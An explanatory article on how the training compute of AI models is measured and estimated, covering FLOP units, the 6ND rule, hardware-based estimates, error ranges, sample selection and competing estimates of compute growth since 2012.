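# Trends in training compute, chip speed and machine learning conference attendance

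## What the three curves measure

Training compute, chip speed and conference attendance are three measures of growth in artificial intelligence (AI). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. Chip speed is the number of arithmetic operations one processor can perform per second. Conference attendance is the number of people who register for or attend the large academic conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. All three have risen steeply since the early 2010s, and writers on AI often show them side by side.

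The three curves are used to argue that AI systems have become far more powerful because AI development now uses far more computation, much faster chips and many more researchers than it did a decade ago.

All three curves measure inputs, and none measures what a system can do, so linking them to AI progress takes a further argument. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, attributes the recent progress of AI largely to rapid growth in the resources behind it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early version of the training-compute curve, is more careful and gives two reasons for tracking compute. The first is that better algorithms and better data are hard to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable". The second is that the compute used to train a single model is more likely to correlate with that model's power than the speed of one chip or the size of the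 largest data centre. The first is a fair reason to start with compute, but it doesn't show that compute matters most.

The three series come from different sources. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, is the main producer of the training-compute series, and it often makes its own estimates because developers do not report a figure. Chip speeds are the top speeds that manufacturers claim in their product specifications, which Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* compiles for over 180 chips. Conference organisers decide what to count as attendance and announce their own figures, which Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, gathers.

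### Training and inference

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, starting with the input, and the last layer produces a prediction. In a language model, the input is text split into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and the prediction is the next token.

Before training, a network's predictions are worthless. Training improves them by repeating one cycle many times. The computer runs some examples through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. It then works back through the layers (the backward pass) and calculates, for each parameter, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. Finally, it shifts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error and takes the next examples.

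Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying a table of A rows and B columns by a table of B rows and C columns takes about 2ABC operations, according to *Performance metrics*, in the documentation of MaxText, a software library for training language models. The result has A × C entries, and each entry needs B multiplications and about as many additions. The designer of a network fixes the sizes of its tables, so anyone who knows the design can calculate the amount of arithmetic per example without access to the computer.

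Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to a rule of thumb in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The forward pass takes about two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the backward pass takes twice as many because, at each layer, the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

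Inference means running the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. It uses only the forward pass, so a model with one billion parameters takes about 2 billion operations to process a token, compared with about 6 billion to learn from one. A single answer takes almost no computation compared with the training run, but a developer trains a model once and may then run it for millions of people. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that most neural-network computing was already used for inference.

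The training-compute curve leaves all of that out, and it usually also omits the experiments before the final run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum with data to 2021, points out that developers also use compute on trial runs while they adjust the design, so the total compute used to develop a model can differ a good deal from the figure on the chart.

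### FLOP and FLOP/s

The floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a unit for counting computation. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers, which are a computer's form of scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is a unit of speed.

*Transformative AI and Compute* compares a number of operations to the distance of a journey, whose duration also depends on the vehicle. One chip working at 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a training run of 10^23 FLOP. A thousand such chips would use the same training compute but finish in about 28 hours if they shared the work perfectly.

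People often use the same abbreviation for a number of operations and for a speed. "FLOPS", with a capital S, normally means operations per second, but "FLOPs", with a small s, can mean either that or the plural of FLOP, and the two sound the same aloud. The discussion under *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an example of someone confusing the two meanings. They had written that the human brain uses about 10^16 "flops" and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, required about 10^23, ten million times more, and wondered why GPT-3 was not more capable than a brain. But the brain figure is operations per second, while the GPT-3 figure is the total number of operations used in training. If both numbers are right, training GPT-3 took as much computation as a brain performs in ten million seconds, or roughly four months.

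More careful sources also label operation counts as if they were speeds. OpenAI's appendix uses "GFLOPS" for the number of operations a network performs on one image and "TFLOPS" for the speed of a chip. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* uses "petaFLOPs" for a count of operations divided by 10^15.

OpenAI's own chart uses a compound unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the arithmetic done by a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second and keeps this up for a day:

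10^15 × 24 × 60 × 60 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

A petaflop/s-day, like a kilowatt-hour, is a rate multiplied by a time to give a quantity. The run of 10^23 FLOP above comes to about 1,160 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI and Epoch AI both sometimes round the unit to 10^20 FLOP, which overstates it by 16%. This is harmless on a chart but can explain why figures in two tables differ.

A larger discrepancy comes from how people count multiply-adds. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one instruction, and some counting software records this as one operation. Chip specifications generally count it as two, and Epoch AI follows that convention. Mixing the two conventions introduces an error of a factor of two.

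### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed also depends on how many bits (zeros and ones) it uses for each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8; INT8 also uses 8 but holds only whole numbers. Shorter formats are less exact, but neural networks tolerate this well. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the operations a chip can do per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for them to shrink further.

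Comparing chip speeds measured in different number formats can therefore exaggerate growth. The online reference *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats for Nvidia's A100 chip. For its successor, the H100, it lists about 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast when both chips are measured at 16 bits, but comparing its 8-bit figure with the A100's 16-bit figure gives a ratio of about 6.3.

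Counts of training compute do not adjust for numerical precision. OpenAI counted every addition or multiplication as one operation regardless of precision, and conceded that this made "FLOP" a "slight misnomer". An 8-bit multiplication in a recent training run adds as much to the total as a 32-bit multiplication did in 2012, though it takes far fewer resources.

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so that they can be added together. It divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses "dense" speeds, which exclude the higher figures that manufacturers quote for calculations where the chip can skip zeros. It chose the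 H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its theoretical peak speed is about 3 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second, at which 10^23 operations would take 34 seconds.

The H100-equivalent is a reasonable way to count hardware but a poorer guide to how much service the hardware can deliver. It is based on peak speed, and real workloads fall well short of that. Inference in particular also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

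### Growth rates and logarithmic charts

Some authors state growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. Suppose a quantity grows by a factor g each year and doubles every T months. One year contains 12/T doublings, so

g = 2^(12/T)

and, solving for T,

T = 12 ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For growth of 5× a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, T = 8.32 / 1.61, or 5.2 months. The table works this out for four rates that recur in the literature.

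| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | about 11.5× | 1.06 | about 205,000× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | about 3,100× |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | about 1,000× |
| 20 months | about 1.5× | 0.18 | 8× |

The top row is OpenAI's 2018 estimate for the largest training runs. After five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months gives a total about 66 times larger than a doubling time of 5.2 months. Rounding the growth rate also changes the total, though by less. OpenAI also described its trend as roughly a factor of 10 each year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months rather than 3.4.

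Charts of training compute nearly always use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount. A quantity that starts at C and grows by a factor of g each year reaches C × g^t after t years. Its logarithm is log C + t log g, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is the number of orders of magnitude per year. OpenAI's chart runs from 10^-4 to 10^4 petaflop/s-days. An ordinary axis is impractical for such a wide range, because most of the points would lie flat along the bottom.

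A logarithmic axis makes large differences look small. OpenAI aimed for its training compute estimates to be correct within a factor of two or three for models after 2012. On an axis of eight orders of magnitude, an error of a factor of three moves a point by 6% of the chart's height, which few readers would notice. Lines for 4× and 5× a year look nearly parallel, yet after ten years one quantity has grown more than nine times as much as the other. The axis also hides absolute size. A quantity growing 5× a year gained four fifths of its current level in the last twelve months, but that year takes up no more of the line than any other. Comparing the steepness of two curves by eye is meaningless if one chart has a logarithmic axis and the other an ordinary one.

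### Moore's law

The usual yardstick for these trends is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 1.41× a year. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the trend in 1965 with a faster doubling, which he later revised. The law covers only the number of transistors, not FLOP/s or price, although both improved along with it for decades.

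Moore's law is a natural comparison for training compute because it represents what developers gain from better chips without any extra effort. If training compute had only kept pace with Moore's law, developers could have done so just by replacing old machines with new ones. Growth well above that rate means they were also buying more chips, running them for longer, or using chips built specially for the work. OpenAI found that training compute doubled roughly every two years until about 2012, then grew much faster.

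Sources do not always use the same doubling time for Moore's law. OpenAI's post originally compared the 300,000-fold growth in training compute since 2012 with an 18-month doubling, which would have given 12×. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves that text. The later version of the post uses a two-year doubling, which gives 7×. The difference is trivial next to 300,000, but it matters for the speed of a single chip. Epoch AI estimates that this speed has grown roughly 1.6× a year since 2015, doubling every 18 months, and credits better chip designs and shorter number formats as well as denser transistors. At that rate, AI chips have beaten the two-year version of Moore's law but only kept pace with the 18-month version.

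## How the compute behind a model is estimated

Most points on a chart of training compute are estimates, because developers seldom publish the figure. Epoch AI's database covers 3,731 models and, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, has a training-compute figure for 1,429 of them (38%), including figures Epoch AI worked out itself.

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that number. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations from the model's size and the amount of data. If the developer has not given enough detail for a count, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. When that is also unknown, it can infer the compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes all three methods.

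### Counting the operations

For most language models the count reduces to one formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. It excludes the final step of the cycle, adjusting the parameter, which happens only once per batch of examples. Epoch AI considers that step small enough to ignore when batches are large.

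Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied this count to GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Their own table has 3.14 × 10^23, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, because they used the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters.

The formula omits part of a step called attention, in which the model compares each token with others in the text. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward pass at 2N operations per token plus a term for these comparisons:

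2 × layers × context × width

The context is the number of tokens the model processes at once, and the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. Since N is about 12 × layers × width², the ratio of the extra term to the main one is about context / (12 × width). For a model with a width of 10,000, the extra term adds under 2% with GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens. With a context of 120,000 tokens, it would equal the main term, and 6ND would give only half the true total. The formula is therefore accurate for GPT-3 but less so for models that train on very long documents.

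Researchers also disagree on which parameters to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding table, which converts each token into numbers, while the later Chinchilla study of scaling laws included it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that both counts are used in the same formula. The choice hardly affects a model as big as GPT-3, but it matters for small ones. One of the smallest models Kaplan and colleagues trained, with two layers and a width of 128, had roughly 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it.

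### Active parameters

The factor of 6 assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, which is false for a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts take up memory but add no arithmetic for that token, in either the forward or the backward pass. N therefore has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for a given token.

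DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, gives its training data as 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, instead of just those active for each token, would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times too much. DeepSeek-V3 activates a fifth as many parameters per token as GPT-3, but it trained on 49 times as many tokens, so it took about ten times the compute.

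Other designs need a correction too. Brown and colleagues used 3 instead of 6 for Google's T5, because one half of the model processes the input, the other half generates the output, and each token passes through only one of them. For many image-recognition networks, 6 is too low, because they apply the same small set of parameters across the whole picture, using each one in many multiplications per image. Epoch AI has a more general rule that covers these cases. Under this rule, the forward pass takes about two operations per connection in the network, and the forward and backward passes together take three times that.

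### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware method ignores the design of the network and asks how much arithmetic the chips could have done:

C ≈ number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × training time

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that many people treat as the start of the deep-learning boom, is a simple case. Its developers, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reported in 2012 that training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics chips. Epoch AI gives 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s as the average FP32 peak of the chips that machine learning papers used that year, and reports that OpenAI assumed 33% utilisation in *AI and compute*. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds, so:

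2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 0.33 × 475,200 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

GPT-3 took more than 600,000 times as much.

Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty. Whether AlexNet trained for five days or six changes the estimate by only 9% either way. But in Epoch AI's tests of similar networks on single chips, utilisation ranged from 30% to 75%, which would put AlexNet's training compute between 4.5 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP.

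A chip falls short of its peak mainly because it has to wait for data. Numbers arrive from memory more slowly than the chip can multiply them, and in a large run they also have to travel between chips. Some work doesn't divide evenly among the processors. Epoch AI cites utilisation of about 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's later LaMDA. It now treats 30–50% as typical of large runs, so an estimator who knows the other inputs and guesses 40% is unlikely to be far wrong.

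There are also two ways to calculate utilisation. Model utilisation counts only the arithmetic that training requires. Hardware utilisation counts all the arithmetic the chips do, including recalculating results they discarded to save memory. Epoch AI prefers model utilisation, but its database includes that figure for only 63 models.

### Checking one method against the other

Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, is unusually well documented, so Epoch AI could estimate it both ways. The model has 70 billion parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens once:

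6 × 7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, whose 16-bit peak is about 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 40%:

1,720,320 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The count is 9% higher. A utilisation of 43.5% would remove the gap, so the assumed 40% could account for all of it.

Epoch AI made the same comparison for a handful of other models and found that the two methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This is good evidence for both methods when developers publish the details. The comparison could only include such models, so it doesn't show how well either method works when developers publish almost nothing.

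### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

The benchmark method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It then finds the point on each curve that matches the new model's score and reads off the compute. Combining many benchmarks makes the result more stable. As a check, Epoch AI leaves out some of the scores and sees whether the estimate stays reasonable.

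The curve holds only if the new model turned compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit it. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The assumption can fail badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to pruning and careful selection of data. Estimating Olmo's size from those benchmarks would give a figure far too high.

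These estimates also can't be used as evidence that more compute makes models better, because they are based on that assumption. Epoch AI says analyses of the link between compute and benchmark scores should exclude these estimates, and labels each estimate with its method so that people can filter out this kind.

### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from misreading the amount of data. D is the number of tokens the model processes, but a developer may instead report the size of the dataset. If a model goes through its dataset four times, a count based on the dataset's size is four times too low. Using the dataset's size can also make the count too high, as with GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues trained on only 40% of the filtered web pages they had collected. Epoch AI knows the number of passes for only 22% of the models in its database.

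The hardware method depends on knowing the number format used in training. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one Nvidia V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits. Epoch AI estimates that this uncertainty alone could change the calculated compute by a factor of four.

DeepSeek-V3 illustrates the same problem in a well-documented model. The technical report gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million for all 14.8 trillion, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that matches the H100's peak speed in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The operation count of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 35% of what those chips could have done at their 16-bit peak, a utilisation well within the normal range. But DeepSeek trained the model with FP8, and utilisation measured against the 8-bit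 peak is about 17%. Someone who had only the chip-hours and assumed a standard 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.3.

The operations used in reinforcement learning are harder to count. This phase follows pre-training, the main phase, in which the model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and its parameters are adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2N operations, and learning from it takes up to 6N more. The dataset size that the developer reports doesn't include these tokens, so 6ND with the pre-training tokens leaves out this phase. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, has the same numbers of total and active parameters as DeepSeek-V3. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey, describes R1's training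 as centred on reinforcement learning. Estimating the compute for that phase by counting operations requires knowing how many tokens R1 generated during training.

A chip-hour total can include training done after pre-training. DeepSeek-V3's total is 2.79 million chip-hours, 5% above its pre-training figure, and the later stages presumably explain the difference. Epoch AI defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, which covers such later training. But it has a separate fine-tuning figure for only 260 models, so its totals for recent reasoning models may well be too low.

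Compute estimates exclude failed runs and experiments by design. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) recorded only the final training run because papers often omit earlier ones. Their dataset later grew into Epoch AI's database, and Epoch AI also advises against counting trial runs. The estimates are therefore a fair measure of the compute needed to repeat a training run once the method is known.

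### How wide the error ranges are

Epoch AI labels its records by how far off the numbers could be. Each label stands for a 90% confidence interval and describes the least certain of three values: training compute, parameters and dataset size.

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | The developer reports the details, or only the utilisation is a guess |
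| Likely | within a factor of 10 | The number format is unknown, as with MedBERT |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses, as with OpenAI's GPT-4 |

These ranges extend both above and below the estimate, so the top of a Speculative range is almost 1,000 times the bottom. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year, so a factor of 31 equals a little over two years of growth, and a factor of three equals about eight months.

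Sevilla and colleagues were more confident in 2022 and expected most of their estimates to be correct to within a factor of about two. When they fitted growth rates, they allowed for this error by multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two and repeating the fit 1,000 times.

Errors of this size affect a trend less than they affect the estimate for a single model. If they are random, many of them cancel out. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. The slope becomes inaccurate when the errors change over time, for example if estimates leave out reinforcement learning just as developers start to do more of it. Errors distort short trends the most. Suppose true growth over four years is 5× a year, or 625-fold in total, and someone calculates it from only the first and last models. If the last estimate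 is too high by a factor of ten, the apparent growth is 8.9× a year. If the last estimate is too low by the same factor, the apparent growth is 2.8× a year.

### How notable models are chosen

A trend also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it meets any of the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*:

- over 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
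- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark
- comparable historical significance
- at least equal importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The rules have changed over the years, and Epoch AI does not state them consistently. Sevilla and colleagues required only 1,000 citations, a figure still given on Epoch AI's main database page. They found the criteria hard to apply to models from 2020 onwards and relied on their own judgement instead. On one page, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one in the top five by training compute at release, and on another as one in the top ten.

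The cost criterion matters most here because cost closely tracks compute. An expensive model qualifies immediately. A cheap model from 2012 may have gathered enough citations since then to qualify, but one from last year has had little time to do so. This tilts the recent end of the sample towards large training runs and could make growth look faster than it was. When a model has many versions, Epoch AI also prefers the one that used the most compute.

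Sevilla and colleagues expected a bias in the other direction. In their data, training compute doubled roughly every 10 months for the very largest models and every 6 months for the rest, so a sample weighted towards large models would show slower growth. Which effect is larger depends on the period and on how many small models are missing.

They also dropped a few models with unusually low compute, such as systems for poker and the card game Hanabi. They picked these out by eye on the chart, then set a numerical threshold to match. They separated the "large-scale" models from the others in the same way. Different thresholds changed the estimated growth rates only slightly, but they were not confident that the large-scale models are a distinct group.

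The early part of the curve is based on far fewer models. In June 2026 the database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. The early models come mainly from textbooks and reviews, so they are the ones that later researchers considered important.

Estimation errors also push up the top of a chart of frontier models. Models qualify by their estimated compute, so a model whose compute is overestimated is more likely to be included, and one whose compute is underestimated is more likely to be left out. Wider error ranges make this effect larger.

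### What developers disclose

Developers now disclose less about frontier models, where compute estimates matter most. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had open-source training code.

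The missing code matters for reproducing or auditing a model, but compute can be estimated without it. Without the parameter and token counts, however, the number of operations can't be calculated, and without the training duration, the hardware method relies on a guess. Stanford HAI notes that training compute "can be estimated independently" and has continued to rise, but estimates based on benchmarks or rumours have a far wider margin of error than those based on published details. Stanford HAI also says that recent comparisons between American and Chinese models cannot be fully substantiated, because American developers have not reported their training compute.

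The AI Index used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026, so it is little help with the closed models of 2026. Unless their developers publish more than they did in 2025, estimates for these models will have to rely on benchmark scores, leaks or partial information about hardware. Epoch AI generally labels such estimates Speculative and marks them on its charts with a small question mark. Some developers disclose only that training took "months" or that the data ran to "trillions" of tokens. "Trillions" could mean 2 trillion or 40 trillion, a 20-fold range, and the number of parameters also has to be guessed.

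## How fast training compute has grown, and where the eras begin

Estimates of how fast training compute has grown since 2012 range from doubling every 3.4 months to doubling every 10 months. Researchers estimate the compute of individual models in much the same way, so most of the disagreement comes from which years and models they include.

### OpenAI's 15 models

The 3.4-month figure comes from *AI and compute*. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 models in the analysis, which runs from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between the two.

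The first and last models are enough to reproduce the doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, and 61 months separate AlexNet (September 2012) from AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), so each doubling took about 3.4 months. The rate therefore depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than was typical for its time. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data. Sevilla and colleagues report that he found GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold in the 31 months between them.

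OpenAI's rule also limits the chart to the field's largest training runs. Its appendix lists important results that took little compute, which OpenAI left out of the analysis. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Seq2Seq, a translation model from 2014, took about the same amount, so those two results alone would show no growth in compute over three years. Leaving out the small runs was reasonable because OpenAI wanted to follow the largest ones, but its growth rate doesn't describe machine learning as a whole.

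Some of the highest estimates are rough. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI estimated about 2.5 petaflop/s-days from the chips and the training time. It then multiplied this by about 32, midway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, because Google's production version was trained on far more data. The result, 79 petaflop/s-days, could easily be off by a factor of three.

OpenAI at first divided its chart into four eras by the number of chips in use. Few people trained on graphics chips before 2012. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from one to eight chips and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. The large runs of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 chips and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. In 2016 and 2017, new ways of splitting the work raised the limit again.

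In an addendum of November 2019, OpenAI reduced these to two eras. It added older results, starting with the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network, and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012. The booms and "winters" in AI funding had little effect on the trend. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude with these older models, but over 53 years that is accurate enough to estimate the doubling time. Compute that doubles every two years grows by eight orders of magnitude in that period, and if the total were wrong by one, the doubling time would still be between 21 and 27 months.

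### Sevilla and colleagues' 123 models

Sevilla and colleagues had about eight times as many models, from 1952 to 2022. For each period, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date. They calculated the 95% intervals by repeating the fit 1,000 times, each time on a new random sample of the models.

| Trend | Models | Ends of the fitted line (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude per year (95% interval) | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
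|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 | 0.2 (0.1–0.2) | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) |
| Deep learning, regular-scale models, 2010–2022 | 72 | 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^22 | 0.6 (0.4–0.9) | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) |
| Large-scale models, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 4 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^23 | 0.4 (0.2–0.5) | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |

The middle line here ends at 2 × 10^22, but Sevilla and colleagues' main table has 2 × 10^18, which is almost certainly a misprint. A rise from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 in 12 years would mean a doubling about once a year, which is too slow to match the slope. Their other tables have 2 × 10^22, which does match it.

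The three lines rise about 1.5×, 4.3× and 2.3× per year. The paper rounds the earliest doubling time to 20 months in its abstract and to 18 in its conclusion. Both lie within the interval, which is wide because the line covers 58 years with only 19 models.

The middle rate is much more certain. The doubling time stays at 5.6 months if the large-scale models go back into the sample, and it is similar across the main branches, at 6.0 months for image recognition and 4.8 for language. For game-playing systems, the central estimate is 4.5 months, but the interval runs from minus 4.1 to 35.5. A negative doubling time would mean that compute was shrinking, so the 13 systems are too few, or too different from one another, to establish any trend.

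### Why the two studies disagree

Sevilla and colleagues limited their larger sample to the years that OpenAI had covered and found nearly the same doubling time. The table gives doubling times in months.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

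(The large-scale figures begin in September 2015, since the authors place no earlier model in that group.)

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is a fair estimate for 2012 to 2017, since it falls within the interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months around the 3.7-month estimate. Applying that rate to other years is misleading.

In the table, compute for all models together doubled every 3.7 months in the earlier period and every 4.5 months in the later one, but every 5.7 months over the whole span, which is slower than either part. This can happen because the trend lines for the two periods don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts some 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The sample has twice as many models after 2017 as before, in less time, and many of them are small. So part of the difference between 3.7 and 5.7 months comes from a change in the mix of models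 rather than slower growth.

Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their result and OpenAI's, either of which would be sufficient. The first is that a single trend slowed after 2017. The second is that very large models split off from the rest in late 2015, and OpenAI drew one line through both groups. That line would be steep because it starts among ordinary models and ends among unusually large ones. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the second explanation because regular-scale models grew at almost the same pace before and after 2017, and because Lyzhov found that a single trend had failed to predict what came next. Their preference depends on the large-scale group, which is the weakest part of the study.

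### When the deep learning era begins

Most accounts start the deep learning era in 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Sevilla and colleagues start it in 2010, arguing that AlexNet's main features were not new. By 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues had built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Researchers had trained image networks on graphics chips since at least 2006. Several systems had beaten older methods by large margins before AlexNet did, and speech-recognition researchers turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012.

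These arguments come from the history of the field, and the compute data can't settle the matter because there is no jump at either date. The choice makes little difference, though. Starting the new era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time from 5.6 to 5.7 months and that of the old era from 21.3 to 19.6 months. The exact date is a matter of convenience, but growth clearly sped up. Even the slowest rate in the interval for the later period is almost twice as fast as the fastest rate in the interval for the earlier one.

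### The case for a large-scale era

Sevilla and colleagues propose that the third era begins in 2015, when a second, higher trend line appears alongside the main one, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. The slope of the main trend doesn't change at that point.

They sorted the models with a Z-score, which states how far a model lies from its neighbours in time. The calculation takes the logarithm of the model's compute, subtracts the average for models published within about two years of it, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out those models are:

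Z = (log C − mean of log C) / standard deviation of log C

Models from 2016 onwards with a Z-score above 0.76 count as large-scale. The study excludes models with a Z-score below −2, which removed five of the 123. It deliberately treats high and low outliers differently to focus on models that push the limits. Both thresholds are based on a choice made by eye, so the Z-score doesn't test that choice.

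A threshold of 0.76 is also quite low. In a bell-shaped distribution with no separate group, 22% of models would lie above it. In the paper's sample for 2016 to 2022, 19 of 79 models (24%) do, so the size of the group is no evidence that it is distinct. The paper lists 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E.

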